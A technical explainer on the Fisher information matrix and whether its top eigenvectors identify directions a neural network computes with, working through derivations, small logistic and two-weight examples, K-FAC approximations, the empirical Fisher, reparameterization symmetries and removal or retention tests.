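# Do the top eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix show what a neural network computes with?

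## The Fisher information matrix and its eigenvectors

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data, but it doesn't show how the trained network gets from an input to an output. Interpretability researchers try to explain this by looking for mechanisms, which are parts of the network that carry out identifiable steps of its computation. The first difficulty is knowing where to look, because a large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights and a single weight seldom means anything on its own.

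The Fisher information matrix is an old statistical tool. For a trained network, it measures how strongly each possible small change to the weights alters the network's predictions. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the changes that alter predictions most. If they also show which weights the network computes with, someone studying a network with a billion weights could examine a few hundred directions instead. Whether they do depends partly on what "computes with" means, since a direction can be important in more than one sense. It also depends on exactly what the matrix measures, which common descriptions often get slightly wrong.

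### Weights, directions and predictions

All the weights of a network can be written as a single list, θ. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) does this by unrolling each layer's weights into a column and stacking the columns. A network with D weights is then one point in a D-dimensional space. A direction is a unit vector in that space, and it sets the proportions in which the weights change. For example, one direction raises weight 12 alone, and another raises weight 12 by 0.6 and lowers weight 40,007 by 0.8. A step, written δ, is a direction multiplied by a length.

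Given an input x, a classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer y. These probabilities, p(y | x, θ), form its predicted distribution. A language model is a classifier in this sense: x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Moving the weights from θ to θ + δ alters the predicted distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much:

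KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If a network gives even odds on a yes-or-no question, a step that moves the odds to 60–40 produces a divergence of 0.02 nats, and one that moves them to 90–10 produces 0.51 nats. The ordinary distance between two lists of weights is a poor substitute, because networks with very different weights can make identical predictions.

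### The definition, and why it measures change in predictions

Take an input x and a label y, and compute the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the weights. Statisticians call this vector the score, s. It has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as that weight rises. The Fisher information matrix, "the Fisher" for short, is the average of the score's outer product with itself:

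F = E_x E_{y ~ p(y|x,θ)} [ s sᵀ ]

The subscript on the inner average means that the label y is drawn from the network's own predicted distribution, so the correct label for x is not used. To estimate F, one runs the network on an input, samples a label from the predicted probabilities, computes the gradient for that label, and takes the outer product of the gradient with itself, which is a D × D matrix. Averaging these matrices over many inputs gives the estimate.

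A short derivation connects this definition to the KL divergence. Fix an input and expand the log-probability after a small step:

log p(y | x, θ+δ) = log p(y | x, θ) + sᵀδ + ½ δᵀMδ + …

Here M is the matrix of second derivatives of log p. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is the average, over labels drawn from the old one, of the old log-probability minus the new one. Hence

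KL = −E[s]ᵀδ − ½ δᵀE[M]δ + …

The first term vanishes. Since s = ∇p / p, its average is Σ_y ∇p, the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities; that sum is 1 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero. For the second term, differentiating the score once more gives M = ∇²p / p − s sᵀ. The average of ∇²p / p is again a derivative of the constant 1, so E[M] = −E[s sᵀ]. Averaging over inputs leaves

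KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

with an error that shrinks like the cube of the step's length. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that the KL divergence, which in general changes if one swaps its two arguments, is symmetric to this order, so for small steps it behaves like a squared distance. The derivation does need second derivatives to exist. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, restrict the second-derivative form to networks with smooth activation functions. That excludes the popular ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a kink there. The outer-product form needs only first derivatives and serves as the definition for both.

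### Inside the matrix

Most classifiers end by computing one number per class, the logits z, and turning these into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one. Let J be the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, with one row per class and one column per weight. The score for label y is then Jᵀ(e_y − p), where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over labels drawn from p gives the formula that Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, analyses, up to a choice between sum and average:

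F = E_x [ Jᵀ (diag p − ppᵀ) J ]

Reading δᵀFδ from right to left, J converts a step δ in the weights into a change in the logits, u = Jδ. The middle factor, diag p − ppᵀ, converts the change in logits into a change in the distribution. The Jᵀ on the left repeats the first conversion, because the form is quadratic, so each input contributes uᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)u = Σ p_i u_i² − (Σ p_i u_i)². This is the variance of the logit change across classes, with each class weighted by its probability. The sensitivity of the predictions to a step is the average of this variance over inputs.

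A step that raises every logit by the same amount has zero variance and doesn't change the prediction. Sun identifies it as the null direction of the middle factor. This factor is also small when the network is confident. Sun shows that its eigenvalues sum to 1 − ‖p‖², which is 0.67 for three equally likely classes but 0.04 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If two inputs have the same derivatives in J, one with the confident prediction therefore adds about a seventeenth as much to the Fisher as one with the uniform prediction.

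The formula also limits how many eigenvalues can be nonzero. With C classes, each input contributes at most C − 1 independent directions, so a Fisher computed from 1,000 inputs and 10 classes has at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues. If the network has a million weights, at least 991,000 perpendicular directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero on those inputs. Soen and Sun also cite work on networks with random weights in which most eigenvalues are close to zero and a minority are large.

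### Eigenvectors, worked out for two weights

An eigenvector of F is a direction v that F only rescales, so Fv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. F is symmetric, so it has D mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues are all zero or more because no step has negative sensitivity. A step of length ε along v changes the predictions by about ½ε²λ nats on average. When the eigenvectors are ranked from largest eigenvalue to smallest, no direction is more sensitive than the first, and each later one is the most sensitive direction perpendicular to all those before it.

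Two weights are enough to see this in numbers. Take a logistic model, which answers yes with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With a single logit the middle factor reduces to p(1 − p), and F is the average of p(1 − p) x xᵀ. Let both weights equal 1.5, and let the data consist of two inputs, A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1). On A the logit is 3, so p = 0.953 and p(1 − p) = 0.0452. On B the logit is 0, so p = 0.5 and p(1 − p) = 0.25. Averaging the two contributions gives

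F = [ 0.1476  −0.1024 ; −0.1024  0.1476 ]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives 0.25 times (1, −1), and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives 0.0452 times (1, 1). These two vectors, scaled to unit length, are the eigenvectors, and (1, −1) is the top one because its eigenvalue is larger. Under the approximation, a step of length 0.1 along the top eigenvector changes the predictions by 0.00125 nats, which matches the exact KL divergence to three significant figures. For a step of the same length along (1, 1), the approximation gives 0.000226 nats and the exact value is 0.000217.

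The model's weights, (1.5, 1.5), point along the eigenvector with the *smaller* eigenvalue and have no component along the top one. The model's output depends on the sum of its two inputs, not their difference. Changing the weights along the top eigenvector would make the output depend on the difference too, and this eigenvector ranks first because the model is uncertain about B. This two-weight example is contrived, and a large network may behave differently. But the example shows that the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that a top eigenvector lies along weights already in use.

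The same model shows that the quadratic approximation holds only for small changes to the weights. Setting both weights to zero is a step of length 2.12 along the low eigenvector. The quadratic formula predicts a change of 0.102 nats, but the true change is 0.251 because the probability of the answer on A falls from 95% to 50%. Deleting part of a network is rarely a small change, so the eigenvalues may not predict its effect well.

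Eigenvectors also depend on choices that don't change the network's behaviour. Martens notes that F depends on how one writes down the weights, whereas the KL divergence depends only on the distributions. If one stores the first weight in units ten times larger, so that w₁ = 10v₁, every prediction stays the same, but the top eigenvector in the new coordinates is about (0.998, −0.070), almost entirely the first weight. The eigenvectors also depend on the set of inputs. Without B, the top eigenvector would be (1, 1).

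### Why "loss curvature" is the wrong name

The Fisher measures how much a model's predictions change when its weights change, and that change may raise or lower the loss. Researchers often describe top Fisher directions as directions of high loss curvature, but the loss depends on the correct labels, and the Fisher doesn't use them. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x, θ) at the true y. Sun defines the Fisher on an unlabeled dataset and notes in a footnote that "curvature matrix" is a loose name for what is strictly a measure of distance. In the two-weight model, a step of 0.1 along the top eigenvector moves the answer on B from 50% yes to 53.5%. The loss on B falls by 0.068 if the true answer is yes and rises by 0.073 if it is no, while the KL divergence on B is 0.0025 nats in both cases.

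Three neighbouring matrices do involve the loss, and papers sometimes use the four names interchangeably.

| Matrix | What it averages | Labels | Matches the Fisher when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | outer products of scores | drawn from the model | – |
| Gauss–Newton | Jᵀ (second derivatives of the loss in the logits) J | true labels, which cancel out for softmax with cross-entropy | the loss is softmax cross-entropy, or squared error with fixed variance |
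| Loss Hessian | second derivatives of the loss in the weights | true labels | the logits are linear in the weights, or the true labels follow the predicted distribution |
| Empirical Fisher | outer products of scores | true labels | the true labels follow the predicted distribution |

The loss Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it deserves the name "curvature" literally. Martens describes it and the Fisher as the same average, of the second derivatives of −log p, taken over different labels: the Hessian uses those in the data and the Fisher those the model would produce. Splitting the Hessian by the chain rule makes the gap concrete:

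H = E [ Jᵀ H_L J + Σ_j r_j ∇²z_j ]

H_L holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and the residual r_j is the derivative of the loss with respect to logit j. For cross-entropy, r_j is the predicted probability of class j, minus 1 if j is the true class. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the Hessian term that contains H_L. For softmax with cross-entropy, H_L is diag p − ppᵀ, which is also the middle factor of the Fisher, so the Gauss–Newton and Fisher matrices are equal. Martens proves this equality for a broader family of output distributions, provided the softmax is treated as part of the loss rather than as the network's last layer.

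The Fisher therefore differs from the Hessian only by the residual term. This term is zero if the logits are linear in the weights, as in the two-weight model, where F is exactly the loss Hessian whatever the labels. It averages to zero if the true labels occur with the frequencies the network predicts. A perfect fit also removes it, and for squared error the Hessian then equals the Fisher, because the Gauss–Newton part does not shrink as the fit improves. For cross-entropy, however, diag p − ppᵀ shrinks at the same rate as the residuals when the predicted probabilities of the correct labels approach 1. Both matrices then approach zero, and their leading eigenvectors may still differ.

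Martens also says that the Hessian and Gauss–Newton matrix coincide for ReLU networks, because each unit is linear on either side of its kink. This is true for the weights of a single layer in an ordinary feed-forward network, but not for weights in different layers, because they multiply each other. If the output is w₂ · w₁ · x, its second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is x, which is not zero.

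The empirical Fisher causes the most trouble in practice because its formula differs from the Fisher's only in the source of y, which it takes from the labels in the dataset. Many programs compute it because ordinary training already produces the gradients it needs. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that it does not estimate the Fisher, because the labels are not samples from the model. It converges to the Fisher at the minimum of the loss only if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data for its capacity. Deep networks that fit their training data almost perfectly do not meet the second condition. Their gradients on individual examples shrink to nearly zero, and so does the empirical Fisher.

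Martens gives a one-weight example in which the empirical Fisher fails to match the second derivative of the loss. The model predicts a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the only observation is 0. The loss is ½θ², up to a constant, so its second derivative is 1 everywhere, and so is the Fisher. The empirical Fisher is θ², which is zero at the minimum.

The empirical Fisher can change the order of the eigenvectors as well as the scale of their eigenvalues. In the two-weight model, it replaces p(1 − p) with (y − p)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true answer to A is yes, the eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 0.002 and (1, −1) is still the top eigenvector. If the true answer is no, the eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 0.907 and (1, 1) becomes the top eigenvector, although the model and its predictions have not changed. High classification accuracy doesn't guarantee that the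 empirical Fisher is accurate. In logistic-regression examples by Kunstner and colleagues, it was badly wrong for models that classified at least 85% of cases correctly, but accurate for a model that reached 73% and whose assumptions matched the data.

Terminology adds to the confusion. Kunstner and colleagues found that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with real inputs and labels sampled from the model, which machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. They also found that some papers drop the word "empirical" from the version with true labels. An experiment on "Fisher eigenvectors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where its labels came from. The correct version, with sampled labels, need not take more computation, because sampling one label per input gives an unbiased estimate with the same computation as an ordinary gradient.

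### Handling the matrix in a large network

A network with a million weights, tiny by current standards, has a Fisher with a trillion entries, which would take about four terabytes of memory at ordinary precision, so nobody stores the whole matrix. But the product of F with any chosen vector is easy to compute, and such products are enough to find the top eigenvectors. In Martens's method, a linearized forward pass multiplies the vector by J, the small middle factor is applied for each input, and ordinary backpropagation then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. When a random vector is multiplied by F repeatedly, its component along the top eigenvector outgrows the others. In the two-weight model the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 5.5, so five multiplications enlarge the top component about 5,000-fold relative to the other. When the leading eigenvalues are close together, the separation takes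 much longer, and individual eigenvectors among them become unstable even though the subspace they span is well determined.

Sun points out that sampling inputs and labels at random adds noise that depends on the fourth power of the derivatives in J, while the Fisher depends on their square, so a few extreme inputs can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. Sun's alternative covers every class of every input in a single backward pass. It multiplies each log-probability by the square root of its probability and a random sign, adds up the results, and takes the gradient of the sum. The outer product of that gradient with itself equals the Fisher on average, and the standard deviation of each diagonal entry is at most about 1.4 times its true value. Each pass yields a matrix with only one nonzero eigenvalue, so recovering many eigenvectors would take many passes.

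The other common approach is to approximate F. Grouping the weights by layer divides F into blocks. The diagonal blocks describe how weights within a layer act together, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how weights in different layers act together. Keeping only the diagonal blocks makes the problem far smaller, but it also means that every eigenvector can be taken to lie within one layer. A mechanism spread over several layers therefore cannot appear as a single direction, regardless of how the network works.

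Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, simplifies further. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced it to speed up training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the result. The gradient for W is then g aᵀ, and the layer's exact block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which forms every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

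F_layer ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. This factorization assumes that a layer's input and the gradient at its output are statistically independent, as *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) states.

K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. In a trained network they generally aren't, because which outputs affect the prediction depends on the input. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and sees two kinds of example equally often. In the first kind, only input 1 is active and only output 1 affects the prediction. In the second, only input 2 is active and only output 2 affects the prediction. If the active inputs and the nonzero output gradients all have size 1, the layer's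 exact block of the Fisher matrix has eigenvalues of ½ for the weights joining input 1 to output 1 and input 2 to output 2, and zero for the two crossing weights. K-FAC assigns ¼ to all four, so it loses the pairing between inputs and outputs that someone looking for a mechanism would want to see.

K-FAC also restricts the form its eigenvectors can take. The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are built from those of its factors, so each K-FAC eigenvector pairs one pattern of input activations with one pattern of output gradients, and its eigenvalue is the product of the two patterns' eigenvalues. Written as a weight matrix, such an eigenvector has rank one. This makes it easy to interpret as a link from one input pattern to one output pattern, but the rank-one form comes from the approximation and is not evidence about the network.

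Martens and Grosse call the factorization "a major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions. They compared it with the exact Fisher on a small network, with four hidden layers of 20 units, partly trained to classify shrunken images of handwritten digits, and found that it reproduced the coarse structure. The *inverse* of the Fisher was approximately zero outside the blocks for single layers and neighbouring layers, but the Fisher itself was not. The layer-wise approximation therefore suits its original purpose, optimization, which uses the inverse. The top eigenvectors have to be computed from the Fisher itself, where the discarded entries linking different layers can be large.

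## Three meanings of "a direction the network computes with"

The claim that a network computes with a direction v in its weight space can mean three things. The first is sensitivity, meaning that a small step along v changes the output. The second is contribution, meaning that the output relies on how far the trained weights already extend along v, so that deleting that part of the weights changes the output, or keeping only that part preserves it. The third is mechanism, meaning that v picks out one identifiable step of the computation. The Fisher information matrix measures sensitivity by definition, so its top eigenvectors are sensitive directions. The dispute is about whether they also show contribution or mechanism.

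### How the meanings come apart

Sensitivity describes how networks close to the trained one differ from it. A small step along v may disturb something the network already does or introduce something it doesn't do yet. In the two-weight logistic model of the previous section, the weights have no component along the top eigenvector, so deleting that component changes nothing, and keeping only that component sets every weight to zero.

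Some layers in real networks behave the same way. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size immediately after computing it. If the network computes the scaling factor from the current activations, multiplying all the layer's weights by a positive constant has no effect. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) notes this invariance for normalized networks. The layer's weight vector is therefore an eigenvector of the layer's block of the Fisher, with eigenvalue zero. Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is perpendicular to it, so the weights have no component along any of the sensitive directions. Deleting the part of the weights that lies along the block's top thousand eigenvectors would change nothing.

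To define contribution, let c = vᵀθ be the component of the trained weights θ along v. Removing v means replacing θ by θ − cv. Keeping only a set of directions means replacing θ by the sum of cᵢvᵢ over that set. Both operations set the removed components to zero by convention. For a fine-tuned model, resetting them to their values before fine-tuning would be just as reasonable and could give a different answer.

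A direction can contribute everything to a network's computation without being a mechanism. Let v be the network's weight vector, scaled to unit length. Removing v sets every weight to zero, and keeping only v leaves the network unchanged. No direction could contribute more, but an interpretability researcher learns nothing from v, because it is the whole network.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe what a mechanism in weight space would have to be. They split a network's weights into components, each a vector in weight space, and train the components to meet four conditions. The components must add up to the network's weights. As few as possible should matter for any one input. Those few should be enough to produce the network's output for that input, no matter which of the others one deletes. Each component should also be as simple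 as possible. In a language model with 67 million weights, for example, they found two small pieces of an attention layer that together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

An eigenvector of the Fisher can fail these conditions no matter how large its eigenvalue is. The conditions concern what the network needs for each input, whereas an eigenvalue is an average over inputs. If only one input in 10,000 uses a mechanism, averaging divides that mechanism's sensitivity by 10,000, so it may rank far down the list even though the network computes with it. Eigenvectors are also perpendicular to one another, which mechanisms need not be.

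### What it costs to remove a direction

A short calculation connects sensitivity with contribution. Removing a set of eigenvectors is the step δ = −Σ cᵢvᵢ. Putting this step into KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ produces terms of the form cᵢcⱼ vᵢᵀFvⱼ. Since Fvⱼ = λⱼvⱼ and the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the terms with i ≠ j vanish, and what remains is

KL ≈ ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ²

where the sum runs over the removed directions. For a retention test, which keeps the top k directions, the sum runs over all the others.

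The effect of removing a direction depends on its eigenvalue λ and on the square of c, the distance the weights extend along the eigenvector. Removing a direction with λ = 1000 and c = 0.01 has an effect of 0.05 nats. Removing one with λ = 1 and c = 3 has an effect of 4.5 nats, ninety times as much, although the network is a thousand times less sensitive to changes along it. The eigenvalue alone therefore doesn't determine how much a direction contributes.

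Researchers have used this kind of formula for decades to prune networks, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) describes the 1990 method Optimal Brain Damage, which scores weight k by ½G_kk θ_k², where G is in practice the Gauss–Newton matrix. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to eigenvectors. It rewrites each layer's weights in the eigenvectors of the layer's K-FAC Fisher, computes λc² for each eigenvector, sums these scores along the rows and columns of the rewritten weight matrix, and deletes the rows and columns with the lowest totals. Ranking by λ alone would be the wrong way to find what a network can do without. Pruning formulas predict a change in the loss, so they have to assume that the gradient of the loss is zero, which Laurent and colleagues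 point out is often false in practice. The KL version doesn't need this assumption, because the KL divergence has no first-order term at any setting of the weights.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured how much the factor c matters. They studied all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on a bracket-matching task at 154 points in its training. For each component they computed the trace of its Fisher, which is the sum of the eigenvalues and measures overall sensitivity. They also computed the sensitivity to turning the component's output slightly up or down. Turning the output down is the same as shrinking the component's output weights, so this second sensitivity is Σ λᵢcᵢ² for those weights. Across training, its median rank correlation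 with the KL divergence from deleting the component was 0.98 after controls for loss, weight scale and training step. For the trace, the correlation was 0.15 with the same controls, and 0.02 after also controlling for the second sensitivity. This is what the formula would predict, though the result comes from one model on one synthetic task and concerns whole components, not eigenvectors.

Single weights show a similar pattern. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. (With labels drawn from the model, the mean square of this product is F_kk θ_k², twice the Optimal Brain Damage score.) Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme values of the product in LLaMA3.2-3B, half a millionth of the model, brought accuracy close to zero on most of their coding,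 mathematics and commonsense tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did much less damage. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) groups the size of a gradient and the gradient multiplied by the value as one method, "gradient detection", and treats both as quick screens before a proper removal experiment, although the first measures sensitivity and the second estimates contribution.

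### Why the formula fails for large removals

The formula assumes that F stays the same from θ to θ − cv. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists the equivalent assumptions for pruning, which are that the step is small and that the Hessian is constant along it. Neither is likely to hold for long in a network. The probabilities in the middle factor of the Fisher shift as the predictions change, and the derivatives in J also shift because the layers multiply one another. So the figure of 4.5 nats above is only a sign that the removal would do serious damage. The logistic example in the previous section showed an error of this kind.

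Ji and colleagues measured how much the weights of Pythia-1B can change before the approximation fails. When they moved a component's weights in random directions by about 2.5% of the weights' typical size, the quadratic formula matched the average KL divergence to within 0.04% in the median case. At 20%, still far less than the 100% change from setting weights to zero, about half of the cases tested had at least one random draw outside the range in which the model's predictions stay essentially unchanged.

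Laurent and colleagues call such estimates "extremely likely to be wrong" when the step is large. The training loss of three image classifiers rose far less when they pruned in up to 140 small steps, recomputing the estimates after each one, than when they pruned all at once. Recomputing helps engineers, but it changes the experiment for anyone studying eigenvectors, because the directions deleted at the end are no longer those of the original network.

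The formula is least reliable for retention tests. If a researcher keeps 100 directions in a network with a million weights, the test deletes the other 999,900. Unless the weights happen to be concentrated in the top directions, this step is nearly as long as the weight vector itself. Most of the deleted directions have eigenvalues near zero, so the formula may predict almost no damage even though the test deletes nearly all of the network.

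### One function, two sets of weights

A model with two weights in sequence shows how badly things can go. Let the output be f(x) = abx, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and let the average of x² be 1. The KL divergence between two such models is half the average squared difference of their outputs. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so

F = [ b²  ab ; ab  a² ]

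This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b², and its eigenvector is (b, a)/√(a² + b²). The function depends only on the product ab, so the weights a = b = 1 (balanced) and a = 10, b = 0.1 (unbalanced) both compute f(x) = x.

| | Balanced: a = b = 1 | Unbalanced: a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.01, 1.00) |
| Eigenvalue λ | 2 | 100 |
| Length of the weights along it, c | 1.41 | 0.20 |
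| Output after removing it | 0 | about −x |
| Predicted cost of removal, ½λc² | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| True cost of removal | 0.5 nats | about 2 nats |
| Output after keeping only it | x | 0.0004x |

With balanced weights, the top eigenvector points along the weights. Removing this direction sets both weights and the output to zero, while keeping only this direction preserves the function. A researcher would conclude that the model computes with it.

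With unbalanced weights, the top eigenvector is almost exactly the weight b. The component along it is 0.2, even though b is only 0.1, because a is so large that its slight overlap with the eigenvector contributes another 0.1. Removing the component subtracts 0.2 from b, which becomes −0.1, and the output flips sign. The formula is nearly exact in this case because only b changes appreciably and the output is linear in b. But it is predicting the effect of turning x into −x, which is hardly what anyone means by deleting a part of the computation. Keeping only the top eigenvector leaves almost no output, so this model fails the retention test even though it is functionally identical to the one that passed. The remaining direction has eigenvalue zero, so the formula predicts no change from deleting it, but the actual change is 0.5 nats.

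The formula had to predict 2 nats both times. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) proves that in networks without biases whose units are linear or ReLU, the sum of each weight times the derivative of the output with respect to it equals the output times the number of weight matrices. This implies that Σ λᵢcᵢ² over all eigenvectors, which equals θᵀFθ, is the same for any two weight settings that compute the same function. Here a single eigenvector accounts for the whole total. The theorem also explains why the prediction is too large. For a regression model like this one with n weight matrices, the formula overestimates the effect of deleting all the weights by a factor of n², which is four here and would be a hundred with ten layers.

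*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version of the rescaling. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by any positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the function unchanged. The gradient and the Hessian both change, and some choice of α makes the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian as large as one likes. The paper is about whether flat minima generalize better, but its construction also applies to the Fisher. The Fisher's eigenvectors, and the effect of removing them, therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach.

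Rescaling can also change which direction has the largest eigenvalue. With a second path, the model becomes f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where the inputs are independent and have variance 1. If a₁ = b₁ = √3, the first path multiplies its input by 3 and has an eigenvalue of 6. If a₂ = 10 and b₂ = 0.01, the second path multiplies its input by only 0.1 but has an eigenvalue of 100. The top eigenvector therefore belongs to the second path, even though deleting that path would cause a loss of only 0.005 nats, compared with 4.5 for the first. Changing a₂ and b₂ to 0.316 each lowers the second path's eigenvalue to 0.2 and reverses the ranking without changing the function.

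### Can a better choice of coordinates help?

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that anyone who rejects the Hessian for this reason should also reject training by gradient descent, because rescaling can turn a tiny gradient into one of any size and direction. Gradient descent works because engineers choose initial weights and architectures that suit it, so the coordinates in which people train networks can't be meaningless. But this doesn't imply that eigenvectors stay the same when the coordinates change.

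A better reply is that training doesn't reach all equivalent weights equally often. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, would pull the unbalanced model towards the balanced one, because for a given product ab that sum is smallest when a and b are equal in size. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) argues that training itself favours flat solutions in networks whose layers simply multiply, even though solutions with one very small layer can be arbitrarily sharp. In the abx model the flattest solutions are the balanced ones. The unbalanced example is therefore extreme, and a trained network may well be closer to the case where removal and retention behave sensibly. How close it is has to be measured, and could differ from layer to layer.

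One can also fix the coordinates by convention. Dividing each weight by its own size turns both versions of the abx model into (1, 1). The top eigenvector is then (1, 1)/√2 in both, and removing it makes the output zero, which actually raises the loss by 0.5 nats. Datta and colleagues show that their product of weight and gradient equals, up to sign, the gradient with respect to the logarithm of the weight. So for a single weight, sensitivity to relative changes and contribution are the same to lowest order. Other papers scale the curvature instead. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses a Hessian adapted to the sizes of the weights, and *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that multiplying the loss Hessian on both sides by a neuron's weights gives a number that doesn't change when layers are rescaled.

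No convention of this sort removes every ambiguity. When two weight matrices multiply each other directly, as the value and output matrices of an attention head do, rotating the space between them leaves their product unchanged. The eigenvectors of the Fisher in the raw weights rotate along with the weights, so removing them has the same effect before and after the rotation. This is no longer true if each weight is divided by its own size, because a rotation changes the sizes of individual weights. Ji and colleagues instead divide each matrix by the root-mean-square size of its entries. This handles rotations and the rescaling of a whole matrix, but not the rescaling of one neuron.

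Kristiadi and colleagues state the general point using a metric, a matrix G that defines which steps have length one. Researchers ordinarily set G to the identity without mentioning it. If G is written explicitly and converted along with everything else when the coordinates change, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the loss Hessian at a minimum, stay the same. The same algebra holds for G⁻¹F. This solves the units problem from the previous section, where storing a weight in larger units changed the top eigenvector. It doesn't solve the abx case, which compares two different points in one weight space, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work. It also doesn't determine which G to use. Setting G to the Fisher itself would make every direction tie, because F⁻¹F is the identity, though F might look like the natural choice. In large networks, F also has no inverse.

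Scientists who fit models with many poorly determined parameters met the same problem earlier. They call a model sloppy if its Fisher eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude. *The geometry of sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2016) redefines sloppiness as a comparison between the metric that measurement noise induces and a reference metric that the scientist must choose. *Causal Geometry* (2020) proposes a reference based on how precisely one can intervene on each parameter. For a neural network, the penalty on the weights could serve as the reference metric. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that rescaling the weights keeps the model the same only if the penalty coefficients are rescaled too, and that the ratio of curvature to penalty then doesn't change. In the abx model, using the penalty as the metric makes the balanced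 and unbalanced versions agree. But one still has to choose the penalty coefficients, since ordinary weight decay applies one coefficient to all weights and doesn't adjust when a layer changes scale.

The remaining option is to compare functions instead of weights. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) considers the set of all predictions a model can make and measures its width in different directions. These widths don't depend on how the model is parameterized. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) suggests calling a combination of parameters important only if its eigenvalue and its width are both large. In the abx model, both top eigenvectors have the same effect on the function, changing its slope. Something similar may hold in real networks. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision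 Boundary* (2023) reports that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network changed its Hessian spectrum but not the link between the top eigenvectors and the boundary between classes. However, comparing functions identifies a behaviour that the model can easily change, while the original hope was to learn which weights produce that behaviour.

### What each meaning predicts

Three kinds of experiment are relevant to the dispute. A removal test deletes the part of the weights along the top eigenvectors. A retention test deletes the rest of the weights. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) uses a retention test, replacing a layer's weights with their projection onto its top k eigenvectors. A third kind of experiment compares the eigenvectors with mechanisms that researchers have identified by other means.

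| If the top eigenvectors are … | Removal test | Retention test | Comparison with known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| only sensitive directions | no prediction, since the cost depends on c | no prediction | no systematic match |
| directions that contribute | the output changes substantially | behaviour survives with few directions | the top subspace overlaps the weights in use, but single eigenvectors need not match anything |
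| mechanisms | one ability fails and the others survive | an ability survives if its eigenvectors do | single eigenvectors match single mechanisms |

Damage in a removal test does not by itself show that the network was using v. The formula ½λc² gives the same value for a step of +c as for a step of −c, so when the step is small, pushing the weights further along v should do about as much harm as removing v, even though it deletes nothing. To show that the network has lost something it was using, a researcher needs to try the opposite push as well, or show that the damage is specific to one ability.

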